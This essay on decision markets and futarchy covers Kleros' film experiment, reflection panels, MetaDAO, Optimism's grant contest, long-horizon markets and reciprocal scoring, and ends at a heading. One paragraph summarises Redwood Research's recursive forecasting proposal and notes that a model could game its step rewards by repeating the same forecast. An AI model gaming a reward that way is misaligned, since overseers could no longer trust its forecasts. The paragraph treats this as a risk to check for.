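In March 2026, Kleros, which runs a blockchain-based court with randomly selected jurors, tried a decision market on a question of taste, described in its *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*. The judge was Clément Lesaege, Kleros' chief technology officer and a co-designer of the Deep Funding market. For each of 16 films, traders bet on the percentile score Lesaege would give it if he watched it. A score of 65 means he liked the film more than 65% of the films he has rated. He would watch the three films with the highest prices, one drawn at random and one of his own choice. Bets on the other 11 made no profit or loss.

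Trading lasted about four weeks and drew 113 participants. Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) gives the results.

| Film | How it was selected | Final market estimate | Lesaege's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *12 Angry Men* | Top three | 71 | 27 |
| *Alien* | Top three | 70 | 23 |
| *Bacurau* | Top three | 67 | 30 |
| *Judge Dredd* | Random | 54 | 37 |
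| *Demolition Man* | Judge's pick | 61 | 76 |

Lesaege gave his three lowest scores to the three films that the market selected. The market's estimates were off by 32 points on average. Estimates from Criticker, the film site where Lesaege keeps his ratings, were off by 38, and ChatGPT using only public information was off by 42. Kleros calls the market's lead over Criticker a real signal, but the market came closer than Criticker on only three of the five films. Guessing 50 every time would have been off by about 22. Lesaege's own ChatGPT, which had a record of his tastes, was off by 19.

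Kleros thinks the market overestimated Lesaege's ratings because he mostly watches films he expects to enjoy and is more likely to rate the ones he liked, so an average film would score below 50 on his scale. That is plausible, but choosing the films with the highest prices also tends to select the ones traders have overrated most, and five films are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

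The design meets the central condition of Chen and colleagues, since every film outside the top three had at least a one in 13 chance of selection. But the organisers didn't divide the payouts by those chances. A trader who knew that Lesaege would give *Bacurau* 30 when its price was 67 would earn 0.37 on each token she bought against it, provided he watched it. If her bets pushed the film out of the top three and into the random draw, she would have only a one in 13 chance of collecting, worth less than 0.03 per token. So a trader with enough money to move the price had a reason to leave an overrated film in the top three. Traders could see which three films were leading, although Kleros' *Movie Score Predictions* told them that nobody knew in advance which five would count.

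The judge's pick causes a different problem, because it depends on what he expects to like. Suppose he would give a film 30 if a lottery made him watch it and 70 if he had chosen it himself. If he is equally likely to watch it either way, the right price for the film "if watched" is 50, which matches neither score. Lesaege also posted the prices of the top three before saying what he thought of the films, so the forecasts may have raised his expectations and lowered his scores.

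He chose all the candidates for the second round himself. Kleros expects this to remove some of the bias, and it may, but the forecasts then cover only films he already wants to see.

### What random choice costs when the options are moral

Lesaege spent only an evening watching *Judge Dredd*, but a city that uses the same method has to spend a year imposing a policy it expects its residents to reject.

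The lottery's average damage looks small, but it falls on the people in the few cases where the city adopts B. In 1,000 decisions like the one between A and B, a 2% lottery adopts B about 20 times. Residents reject it in about 18 of those cases, compared with 8 if the city had adopted A, so the lottery adds ten rejected policies to the 400 or so that the city would have had anyway. People in those 20 cases could fairly complain that the city expected them to reject the policy and imposed it to keep its forecasters honest. Doctors who assign treatments by lottery can usually answer that they don't know which is better, but the city can't say this because it has just collected forecasts that favour A.

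Some options are wrong to risk at any probability. No one should decide by lottery whether Ines adopts a child, for example. The city can remove such options before it asks for forecasts, but it can't safely do so afterwards. If it exempts any policy with a forecast below 0.2 from the lottery, the forecaster can again report 0.05 for A and keep her false forecast from being tested. Hudson's competing forecasters partly solve this problem, because the city can then draw lots only among policies it would be willing to risk if it knew the true probabilities, and each forecaster still does best by reporting honestly. But that proof again assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

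*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasters on something the city can observe whichever option it chooses. The city could brief one panel on A and another on B, pay forecasters according to both panels' votes, and then adopt the policy with the better forecast. But the forecasters would be predicting what people think of a policy before living under it, and the city wanted to know what they would think after a year. It can compare the early and later verdicts only for policies it adopts, and those will mostly be the ones that looked good beforehand.

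## Futarchy when the bets are about values

Under futarchy, voters choose what a decision market's bets are about before anyone places them. Hanson (2000), in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, proposed that elected representatives define how to measure national welfare and oversee the measurement afterwards, while speculators bet on which policies will raise it. If market prices clearly indicate that welfare would be higher with a proposed policy than without it, the policy becomes law.

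Hanson calls the measure GDP+. A very simple version averages the square root of GDP over all future years, with later years counting slightly less. Representatives could add lifespan, leisure, happiness, or the welfare of foreigners and animals. The measure could therefore include the welfare of farmed fish, if representatives voted to add it and decided how much it should count.

### Voting first and betting second

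This division of labour assumes that people can settle what they want before traders work out how to get it. Hanson suggests that voting could be slower and less expert than in today's democracies if values change more slowly than beliefs about policy and take less expertise to judge. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs separate so easily. They are especially hard to separate in questions of reflective endorsement, because a new belief can change a value. For example, a resident who learns how fish respond to injury may start to care more about their suffering.

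Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that he wants to reform how democracy aggregates information and "leave the value part alone". But if residents would value different things once they knew more, the reformed democracy would still act on their less informed values.

Under the rules in Hanson's paper, a policy that would raise welfare as defined today still fails if prices in another market clearly indicate that it would lower welfare as representatives will define it a year later. Hanson meant this veto to catch mistakes in the formula, but it also lets traders bet on how representatives will change their minds. A footnote credits Peter McCluskey with a bolder idea. Private groups would propose welfare formulas, and traders would bet on which one will make the fewest errors when juries or the legislature later judge a random sample of hypothetical choices. If those juries deliberated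 for two weekends, traders would be forecasting the jurors' considered values.

### An index, a survey or a panel

Suppose the city tries futarchy on the fish proposal. It could bet on a voted index that gives weight w to a fish-welfare score and 1 − w to a school-meals score. Traders expect the proposal to raise the fish score by 10 points and lower the meals score by 2, so it changes the index by

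10w − 2(1 − w) = 12w − 2.

The proposal passes if w is above one-sixth. Traders can predict both scores correctly without helping the city decide whether w should be 0.1 or 0.3, which is most of what the city wanted to know.

The city could instead ask residents a year later how satisfied they are with school food, and let traders bet on the average answer. Nobody has to set w, and traders have a reason to anticipate how residents' values will shift. Kleros's film market was a small version of this, with one judge. One drawback is that fish can't answer the survey. Another is that a policy can succeed by changing residents' attitudes. If better cooking would raise average satisfaction from 6.0 to 6.2, and a poster campaign praising the existing food would raise it to 6.4, the prices favour the posters.

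In the third design, residents vote on a reflection procedure, and traders bet on whether a panel following that procedure would endorse a proposal. The city adopts the proposal if the price is above 0.5. A panel can meet before the city adopts anything, so the city can settle the bets on a random sample of proposals and cancel the rest, much as it did with audits.

| Design | Residents or their representatives vote on | Traders forecast |
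|---|---|---|
| Index | The components and their weights | The policy's effect on each component |
| Satisfaction survey | The question, the date and who answers | How residents will feel by then |
| Panel verdict | Who sits, who briefs them, how long they meet, what majority counts | What the panel will conclude |

With the panel, traders bet on how much fish suffering matters, rather than voters deciding it. Moral claims about fish then affect the price only if traders expect them to influence the panel.

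When the forecast is uncertain, voters still have to choose between following the likelier verdict and giving extra influence to a less likely verdict with more at stake. Suppose the panel sets the weight w instead of judging the proposal, and traders give a 60% chance that it will choose 0 and a 40% chance that it will choose 0.5. The expected weight is 0.2, so the proposal raises the expected index by 0.4 points and passes. If the panel instead votes on the proposal itself, following the weight it would have chosen, there is a 40% chance that it endorses the proposal, so the proposal fails.

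Setting a weight is closer to Hanson's plan. He worries that representatives might write a particular road into the definition of welfare, and he would let courts strike out such terms. A welfare measure that consists of the panel's vote on one policy looks much like one of those terms.

### Choosing the procedure for its answer

Residents vote on the procedure based on their current values. If most of them think animals don't matter, they may choose a briefing with no biologists in it, and the panel's verdict will largely match the residents' original view. Another panel could choose the procedure, but somebody would have to decide how that panel deliberates, and so on without end.

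Markets can make this worse. Suppose traders price endorsement at 0.7 if biologists address the panel and at 0.4 if they don't. Once those prices are public, a resident who dislikes the proposal can try to block it by voting against inviting biologists, so the vote on procedure becomes a vote on the proposal itself.

The city can reduce this problem by holding the vote before trading opens and using the same procedure for every proposal over several years. A resident can't easily tell whether letting experts address the panels will favour her side when the panels cover everything from school meals to cemetery rules. This works less well for someone who cares about a single theme, such as animals, that runs through many proposals.

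The regress shows that no procedure is free of its founders' values, but the same is true of every constitution. Some starting points, such as a balanced briefing, are still better than others. Residents may even vote for something better than their private values. A commenter on a post by Hanson guesses that many members of Congress who passed the Civil Rights Act held racist values.

The worry that very few people will really choose is harder to answer. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) discusses DAOs, online organisations whose members usually govern by voting with digital tokens. It warns that a few parties might determine the design of a futarchy market, and the values embedded in it, even if the members approve the design in a routine vote. In the city, those parties would be the officials who draft the procedure. Offering residents several procedures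 from rival drafters would help more than asking them to approve one.

### Trading on a verdict you can influence

Hanson considers whether traders might do harm to win their bets. The closest real case he gives is an employee of the broker PaineWebber who bet $20,000 that its share price would fall, then in 2002 set off a "logic bomb" in a thousand of its computers. The bomb did $3 million of damage, but the price didn't fall and the man was soon caught. Hanson argues that even fewer people could damage a whole nation's welfare.

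A panel of 25 is a much easier target. If each member has a 55% chance of voting yes, guaranteeing one member's yes raises the chance of endorsement from about 69% to about 76%. A trader holding 100,000 contracts that each pay $1 on endorsement would gain about $6,400 on average from that one vote. The city would need to cap holdings and keep the panellists' names secret. To protect against corrupt measurement, Hanson suggests having several agencies measure the same thing and taking the median. The city would therefore need to run three panels and take the majority verdict, at three times the cost.

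Legal persuasion is harder to deal with. Hanson would stop markets from approving any policy that substantially changes how welfare is measured. But if a panel's verdict is the measure, biology lessons and cheap aquarium tickets could both change it by changing the views of residents who will sit on the panel. The city can't exempt every policy that might change someone's mind. The incentive to persuade has some benefit, since Hanson notes that traders who have finished betting on a secret have a reason to reveal it. But a trader earns just as much from a falsehood that the panel believes.

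### Money and authority

Hanson answers the worry about rich traders by saying that betting markets "are not opinion polls where the rich get more votes." Traders who push a price away from the truth lose money to people who know better, and the city can also limit how much each person bets. This reply works quite well when a panel's vote settles the bets, because a wholesaler's dislike of the fish proposal doesn't change how the 25 strangers on the panel vote.

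It depends, however, on other people being willing to trade against her. Suppose the right price is 0.7, and she sells 50,000 contracts at just under 0.5 to block the proposal. She expects to lose about $10,000, which is worthwhile if the policy would cost her $200,000 in sales. Hanson would expect other traders to keep buying the cheap contracts until she gave up. They will do so only if they are confident that 0.7 is the right price, and few people have a record of predicting how panels will judge questions about fish. Residents who know how their neighbours think may also have little money to bet.

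Even an accurate market price may not give the council authority to act on it. If polls could predict an election with 99% certainty, people would still expect to vote. A price of 0.95 gives the council good evidence of what a panel would say, but it doesn't show that residents have agreed to be governed by forecasts. They could agree to this in a referendum while keeping the right to demand a real panel by petition. As with audits, only panels that the city drew at random should then settle bets, not those demanded by petition.

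Market prices also don't include traders' reasons. Hanson counts this partly as an advantage, because voters who enjoy their political illusions don't have to face what speculators believe. That advantage fits poorly with a scheme about reflection, because reflecting involves questioning such illusions.

### MetaDAO's token prices

Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* describes MetaDAO, a blockchain platform, as the first large-scale use of futarchy in governance. Projects on MetaDAO judge proposals by a fixed measure, the price of their own token. Solana Compass' *MetaDAO* explains that people trade the token for three days in two markets, one for if the proposal passes and one for if it fails. An outsider's proposal passes if the token's average price is at least 3% higher in the "pass" market. The project team's own proposals pass unless the average price is more than 3% lower in that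 market.

Between November 2023 and late 2026, 14 organisations decided 96 proposals this way. In June 2026, one project paid its holders $0.15 a token and closed down. In September, another decided to destroy about a quarter of its token supply. Token price is a sensible measure for such questions because most of the people affected own the token and want it to be worth more. Temporal's *Futarchy as Trustless Joint Ownership* presents futarchy as a way for people to own an asset together, and for that purpose they hardly need to vote on what to measure.

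The markets have been small. Galaxy counted 10,318 trades between May 2024 and early 2025, averaging $219 each, or roughly $54,000 per decision. Trading on proposals then rose from $205,000 in the third quarter of 2025 to $3.6 million in the fourth, according to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*.

Attempts to buy a decision have failed in at least two cases. Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO* gives the founder's account of a trader who spent $250,000 trying to push through a proposal to buy $50,000 of tokens at a discount. In 2026, somebody proposed draining about $1.5 million from the Umbra project's treasury. The proposal lost, though one news outlet thought the margin was not enormous.

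*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that proposers with enough to gain can still profit by influencing the prices, so somebody trustworthy has to screen proposals. A commenter on the post replies that the problem is more theoretical than practical, because traders would heavily discount a token if its holders seemed to tolerate such proposals. MetaDAO has kept some gatekeepers anyway. Its team can overrule the markets in extreme cases, and according to a disclosure page on Blockworks, any three of six key-holders can cancel a proposal.

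A token's price also moves for reasons unrelated to how well the project is governed. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere* attributes a 58% rise in MetaDAO's own token over a month in 2026 more to new exchange listings than to income, which had fallen by nearly 80% in the first quarter. A listing should lift the "pass" and "fail" prices about equally, so it needn't distort a particular decision.

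### Optimism's grant contest

Optimism, a collective that runs a blockchain network, compared futarchy with its usual grants committee in 2025. Each method chose five of the same 22 projects to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. Optimism judged the choices by the increase over 84 days in "total value locked", the dollar value of assets that users deposited with a project on Optimism's family of blockchains. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 people made 5,898 trades with play money, after the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots.

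The market and the committee agreed on two of their five projects. Deposits in the market's five grew by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the committee's five, mainly because of Balancer & Beets, which had missed the committee's top five by one point. The market's choices included the two best performers and the worst.

The forecasts were poor. They predicted a total of $239 million of growth for the five winners, but a critic who replied to the report put the actual figure at about $31 million. The favourite, Rocket Pool, was forecast to grow by $59 million and finished at zero. Traders were apparently confused about whether deposits of Rocket Pool's token in other projects would count. If traders can misread a definition shown on the screen, they could also misread "would endorse on reflection".

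Optimism concluded that futarchy had chosen projects at least as well as the committee but had predicted amounts badly. It partly blamed play money, since traders lost no real money on inflated forecasts, and suggested using real stakes and a measure less affected by outside events. Real stakes would improve the incentives but would again give wealthier traders an advantage. A participant on Optimism's forum also warned that teams could easily coordinate to favour their own projects.

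Critics on the committee were harsher in *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance*, where they objected that most of the growth came from rising prices and that deposits in Balancer & Beets had fallen when measured in the cryptocurrency ether. They also complained that the trial had made them guess at future markets without learning how projects would use the grants. Each method chose only three projects that the other didn't, so the result can't show which method chooses better.

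A contest may only need forecasts that rank the options correctly, even if they are all far too high. But the city adopts any proposal priced above 0.5, so inflated prices would make it adopt proposals that most panels would reject.

### From prices to considered judgments

Neither trial measured what anyone would endorse after reflection. A token holder who decided that a project was harmful would affect its price only by selling, and someone without that concern could buy the tokens. Deposits reflect considered judgment even less, because their dollar value can rise while their owners do nothing.

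A market on a funding round run by Filecoin, a data-storage network, came closer to a bet about values. *Retroactive* funding rewards work already done, and *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* describes bets on which projects would end up among the best- and worst-funded tenth. The final allocation settled the bets, so traders were forecasting a collective judgment of what the work deserved. The organisers saw notably more trading on the top projects than on the bottom ones, which suggests that a city might struggle to attract forecasts about proposals few people like.

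In its next contest, Optimism could brief a random panel of its members when the season ends, ask them which grants they would make again, and pay traders according to the answers. The panel would still judge only the projects that received money, unless Optimism also funded a few at random.

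## Prediction markets that resolve decades later

Most of the bets described so far could pay out within about a year. Suppose the city wants to know how a later generation will judge the fish proposal, and opens a market on whether a panel of residents in 2075 will endorse it. The panel will meet, so each contract will eventually pay $1 or nothing, but the wait alone would weaken the market.

At 4% interest, a dollar due in fifty years is worth 1 ÷ 1.04⁵⁰, or about 14 cents, today. Suppose the contract trades at 0.60 and a trader has good reason to think the chance of endorsement is 0.70. If she buys and holds, she expects to turn 60 cents into 70, which is a return of

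(0.70 ÷ 0.60)^(1/50) − 1 ≈ 0.3% a year.

Suppose a trader thinks a contract has a 70% chance of paying $1 in 2075 and plans to hold it until then. A dollar paid in 2075 is worth about $0.14 now, so she would buy only below 0.70 × 0.14, or about $0.10. She would bet against the contract only at a price above $0.96, because a 30% chance of $1 in 2075 is worth about $0.04 now. Between $0.10 and $0.96, she has no reason to trade even if she thinks the price is wrong, because a savings account pays more.

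Shorter waits matter too. *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025) imagines someone who is 80% confident in 2025 that JD Vance will win the 2028 election. Because she could hold government bonds instead, she should pay less than 64 cents for a contract that pays $1 if he wins. (Compounding 4% over four years gives about 68 cents.)

Waiting also pushes prices towards 0.50. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) explains this with a model by the economist Werner Antweiler. At a price of 0.20, a bet on "yes" ties up 20 cents and a bet on "no" ties up 80. A two-cent error therefore returns about 11% on a "yes" bet and 2.5% on a "no" bet. People who think the price is too low have more reason to trade than people who think it is too high, so low prices end up too high. The reverse happens to high prices.

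Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, found that the wait for a payout affects prices on Polymarket, a large blockchain-based exchange. In a market on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, "no" traded at around 96 cents for months. Traders may have thought his return less than 4% likely and still not bid higher, because a buyer at that price earned only 4.2% for locking up money for most of the year. Across many near-certain contracts, traders seemed to require an average return of between 3% and 7% a year, depending on how the researchers estimated it. Near-certain contracts were more underpriced the further they were from resolving, and adjusting for this return removed 48–88% of that pattern.

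The adjustment did much less for overall accuracy. In the markets studied, the Brier score was 0.032 in the last month before resolution and 0.107 more than 180 days before it, and the adjustment improved the second figure by only 0.6%. Most of the difference probably arose because distant events are harder to predict, which no payment scheme can change.

### Paying interest on the bets

If the exchange invests traders' money and passes on the interest, waiting costs them less. At 4%, $60 in bonds grows to about $426 in fifty years. If a trader instead spends the $60 on contracts priced at 0.60, and their real chance of paying out is 0.70, her expected value with interest is about $497. This gives her a reason to correct the price, although she has a 30% chance of losing everything and must wait fifty years for the extra $71 in expected value.

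Maresca tested the effect of interest with simulated traders. In each market, ten copies of the language model GPT-5.2 received noisy evidence about an event whose true probability was 5% or 95%. They could bet on the event or keep their money for bonds and stocks.

| Time to resolution | Interest on bets | Average error of final price | Share of wealth in bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four days | No | 2.0 points | 75% |
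| Two years | No | 2.8 points | 17% |
| Two years | Yes | 2.1 points | 62% |

Paying interest removed about 83% of the extra error, but the extra error was small to begin with. Antweiler's model, adapted to the experiment, had predicted about 6 points. Participation changed more, which matters because thin markets are easier to manipulate. Participation in real markets might be lower, since Maresca left out cautious traders after they hardly bet in pilot runs.

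Exchanges already pay interest, but not on terms that suit a fifty-year bet. Kalshi, an American exchange, began paying 4.05% a year on cash and open bets in October 2024. Its help page now lists a rate of 3.50% for eligible US customers with an average balance of at least $250, and Kalshi can change the rate at any time. It calculates interest from the latest traded prices, so a trader whose contracts fall from 50 cents to 25 earns half as much interest on them, even if her prediction eventually proves correct.

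Polymarket pays holders a variable 4% reward from its own treasury on 13 listed events, none due later than the 2028 presidential election. Someone who holds equal amounts of "yes" and "no" in these markets collects the reward without favoring either outcome. Gebele and Matthes worry that this could lead traders to demand higher returns in markets without the reward, although they haven't clearly seen it happen. The brokerage Interactive Brokers advertises 3.13% on forecast contracts.

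Bond-like interest on bets won't attract people who would otherwise own stocks. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate*, a post on an economics blog, puts the average return on a random basket of stocks at about 7% a year. At that rate, $60 grows to nearly $1,770 in fifty years, far more than the $497 from the bet.

The exchange could let people bet in shares of a stock fund, so that a trader stakes 0.60 of a share to win a whole one. But the price would then be distorted if values depend on wealth. Suppose a rich future and a poor one are equally likely. A share is worth $40 in the rich future, where the panel endorses with probability 0.9, and $10 in the poor one, where it endorses with probability 0.3. The overall chance is 0.6, but a trader who cares about expected dollars would pay

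(0.9 × 40 + 0.3 × 10) ÷ (40 + 10) = 0.78 of a share.

### Selling before the answer comes

A trader can sell her contract before it resolves in 2075. If she buys at 0.60 and sells at 0.70 a year later, she earns nearly 17%. A commenter on *Higher order forecasts* points out that ordinary markets should, in principle, already work this way.

At 4% interest, a trader who buys at 0.60 and hopes to sell at 0.70 does better than with bonds only if the price corrects within about four years. The next buyer will pay 0.70 only if she expects to resell at a good price, and so on until somebody holds the contract to the end. If traders expect the price to stay at 0.60 for decades, none of them gains by correcting it, even if they all believe 0.70 is right.

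*Iterative Prediction Markets* proposes making the short bets explicit. Software would create a series of short markets, each forecasting the next, with the event itself settling the last one. If each contract pays the next market's price, and traders always price it at their honest expectation, then

p₀ = E[p₁] = E[p₂] = … = E[y],

where p₀ is today's price, p₁ and p₂ are the next two, y is the panel's verdict and E is what traders expect today. The payment has to be the next price itself. If a contract instead paid $1 whenever the next price was above 0.50, it would trade near $1 when everyone expected 0.70.

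This solves the problem of waiting, but it makes each trader depend on all the later ones. A trader in 2030 is paid according to the price in 2031, whatever the panel says in 2075, so honest pricing is at best an equilibrium in which traders price honestly because they expect later traders to do the same. Small shared errors also add up. If each year's traders overestimate the next price by 0.2 points, today's price is 10 points too high over a chain of fifty yearly contracts. And anyone holding this year's contracts can profit by pushing up next year's price on the day theirs settle.

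Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* applies the same idea to AI models motivated only by near-term rewards. At each step, the model predicts its own next forecast, and its reward depends on how well the two match. The final forecast is scored against the real outcome. Developers have to keep control of the rewards until that outcome is known. A model could also score well at every step but the last by repeating the same forecast, so developers would need to check that its forecasts respond to new evidence.

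### Prizes for being right early

The city could put prize money in a fund today and pay it out in 2075 to people whose forecasts moved the published probability towards the panel's verdict. Moving it from 0.60 to 0.70 improves the Brier score by 0.07 if the panel endorses and worsens it by 0.13 if it doesn't. If 0.70 is right, the expected improvement is 0.01. At $1,000 for each full point of improvement, the forecaster can expect $10 in 2075, which is worth $1.41 today. Because the fund earns interest, the city can promise about seven times as much as it sets aside.

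A prediction market can safely reward earlier moves more than later ones, but not the reverse. Suppose the published forecast is 0.70 and a forecaster agrees with it. Moving it to 0.50 lowers her expected score by 0.04, and moving it back raises her expected score by 0.04. If later moves counted double, she could gain by moving the forecast to 0.50 and then back to 0.70.

A forecaster aged 40 would be about 90 when she received the prize. She could sell her claim to an investor, but the investor would have to judge how good her forecast was, which is what the city wanted to know.

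### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

All these remedies assume that someone can forecast decades ahead better than a simple rule can. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) provides rare evidence about this. In 1988, 13 forecasters judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a similar list, and also judged how likely 40 possible border changes and secessions were.

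The researchers compared specialists in each subject with well-educated forecasters from outside it. They also scored a rule that assigned every case the base rate, the share of cases in which change happened. This rule used hindsight, since nobody could have known those shares at the time. The table gives average Brier scores.

| Subject | Years ahead | Specialists | Other forecasters | Base-rate rule |
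|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Scores worsened with time partly because more countries had changed by the later dates, which made outcomes harder to predict. Comparing the forecasters with the base-rate rule is therefore more informative than looking at their scores alone. At 25 years, nuclear specialists still had only half the rule's error. On borders, specialists did no better than anyone else, and the forecasters' advantage over the rule shrank from about a third at 5 years to about an eighth at 25.

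Tetlock and colleagues chose outcomes that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them. Nobody in 1997 could have been expected to name the American president 25 years later. They also left out countries like Iceland, which were so unlikely to build a nuclear bomb that forecasting them would take no skill.

The evidence is limited because only three countries became declared nuclear powers, and two of them counted in both years. Forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. When the researchers extrapolated the trend, border forecasts became no better than always answering 50% just after fifty years, while nuclear forecasts still beat that very low standard.

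Predicting the 2075 verdict on fish seems more like predicting a border change than predicting whether a country will build a bomb. Specialists understand the engineering needed to build a bomb, but nobody has a comparably reliable theory of how a city's values will change.

### Pricing a change of culture

Suppose traders think that by 2075 there is a 60% chance that most people will eat fish grown from cells. Considering the suffering of farmed fish would then cost almost nothing, and a panel would endorse the proposal with probability 0.95. Otherwise, the city will depend on fish farms for jobs, and the probability is 0.20. The correct price is

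0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.65.

This could forecast the panel's vote very accurately while containing almost no information about how reflection affects people's views. Residents in the first future might approve before reading the briefing.

The city could separate the two by polling the 2075 panel before and after it deliberates, as deliberative polls do, and running a market on each result. If both markets trade at 0.65, traders expect deliberation to barely change the chance of a majority. If the first trades at 0.40 and the second at 0.65, they expect deliberation to raise that chance by 25 percentage points. Even then, the forecast is about how reflection will affect the people of 2075. They will know more about fish than today's residents, but they will also have grown up with whatever the city chose in the meantime, so whether they are better judges remains disputed.

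### Whether anyone will be there to pay

If the institution running the market has a 2% chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting fifty years is only 36%. The rules for failure therefore affect today's price. In a filing with the American futures regulator, Kalshi changed its rules so that if missing data prevent a contract from resolving, the exchange decides on a fair payout. If traders expect a "fair" payout of 0.50 whenever the city's institution fails, a contract with a 0.70 chance of endorsement is worth

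0.36 × 0.70 + 0.64 × 0.50 ≈ 0.57,

even before any discount for waiting. Refunding the bets would avoid this, but the price would then describe only futures in which the institution survives. These may be richer or more stable than the others, and their residents may have different values.

An institution can also survive under someone else's control. Delay favors anyone planning this, because an honest trader who corrects the price today has to wait fifty years to be paid, while a fish-farming company can buy contracts in 2074 and then pressure whoever chooses the panel. Traders who foresee this will include it in the price decades earlier. Separate trustees for the money and the panel, neither able to appoint the other, would make capture harder, though they might not stay separate for fifty years.

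### Fixing the question or letting it evolve

For this year's panels, each forecast can specify the exact procedure that will settle it, but this becomes harder over fifty years. Tetlock and colleagues use a clairvoyance test, under which a question is clear if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. Although their questions were about national borders and nuclear weapons, they still had to consider disputes over how to code the results. India, for example, had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but counted as a declared nuclear power only from 1998. They had also coded the border between China and India as unchanged, and coding it as changed would have raised the 25-year border score from 0.15 to 0.17.

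Fixing the question now would still keep later officials from adjusting it to suit themselves. But by the time it resolves, "farmed fish" might not clearly include fish grown from cells, and "suffering" might have a technical meaning that today's residents wouldn't recognise. The city could also choose 25-year-olds as judges now and recall them in their seventies, but some would have died, and the rest would have lived through the same cultural change as everyone else.

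Letting a standing committee update the wording and the panel rules would keep the question closer to its original purpose. But traders would then have to predict fifty years of committee decisions, and anyone with a large bet would have a reason to seek a seat on the committee.

The city could run both versions. One contract would resolve under today's wording and rules, with a glossary and a sealed copy of the briefing, and the other under whatever wording and rules the committee has adopted by 2075. If the first trades at 0.55 and the second at 0.75, traders expect the amendments to raise the chance of endorsement by 20 percentage points, and residents can ask why.

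Holding a panel every ten years, with a separate contract on each, would also help. A trader who corrects a price from 0.60 to 0.70 would still earn only about 1.6% a year over ten years, so the city would need to pay interest on these contracts too. The panels would also reveal problems with the question as it aged. If members in 2035 can't agree on what "farmed fish" covers, the city will have forty years to fix the evolving version.

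## Scoring forecasts against other forecasters

The city could score each forecast against another forecaster's prediction of the same verdict. It could then pay its forecasters next week, without waiting for 2075 or convening a panel. This method depends on the other forecast being a good substitute for the missing vote.

### Predicting another team's median

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed dividing forecasters with strong track records into two teams that can't communicate. A forecaster's prize shrinks as the squared distance between her forecast and the other team's median grows. If she expects the other team to work hard and forecast well, her best guess at their median is also her best guess at the answer.

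Lehmann describes this as a group version of an older game, in which two strangers label the same picture and win if their labels match. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species. Using a team's median reduces the pressure to withhold knowledge but doesn't remove it.

When forecasters are scored against each other, honesty is only one of several possible equilibria. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a large prize if their answers match. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an equilibrium, because anyone who deviates loses the prize. If everyone knows that at least one of them always does the modelling, and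 expects careful work to lead everyone to the same number, only the last equilibrium remains.

A forecaster may also know something that the other team doesn't, such as the contents of an untranslated article. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams rarely miss anything useful. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article and shares what she finds, the team has about a 0.5% chance (0.9⁵⁰) of missing it. Friends on opposite teams could still agree on their answers in advance, so the organisers would need to keep the teams anonymous.

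### Two tests of reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants ten questions about the end of that month, on matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. These questions did resolve, so the researchers could check the forecasts' accuracy. Each participant gave a best guess and a range. The participants were in groups with different rules for winning, and five people in each group won $100.

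The table gives each group's median error. Zero is the average error of the group whose winners were drawn by lot, and lower numbers are better.

| How to win | Participants | Error of best guess | Error across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Come closest to the outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Come closest to a panel of superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

Both accuracy incentives beat the lottery. They did not differ significantly on best guesses (p = 0.40), but scoring against outcomes did slightly better on the full range (p = 0.03).

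In this experiment, ordinary participants predicted the forecasts of 17 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament, and the researchers scored the superforecasters against the real outcomes. Lehmann points out that no two teams predicted each other. The result is good evidence that people forecast carefully when told to match experts who are scored against real outcomes, but much weaker evidence about two teams scored only against each other.

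The second study did use two such teams, each with about a dozen accurate forecasters. In the summer of 2020, they predicted how many Americans COVID-19 would kill that year, and how many it would kill if the government immediately imposed each of 11 policies or two combinations of policies. Nobody could ever observe most of these outcomes. After two weeks without contact with each other, the teams ranked the policies by lives saved in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.83.

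That agreement doesn't show that the rankings were right. The question without a new policy did resolve, and the median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, while the official count was nearly 379,000. For 2021 the median forecast was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. A forecaster who foresaw these numbers, and also foresaw that the other team wouldn't, would have earned less by reporting them. Later research supported parts of the policy ranking, such as the small benefit of banning large gatherings, but found weaker support for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had rated the best single policy.

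In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

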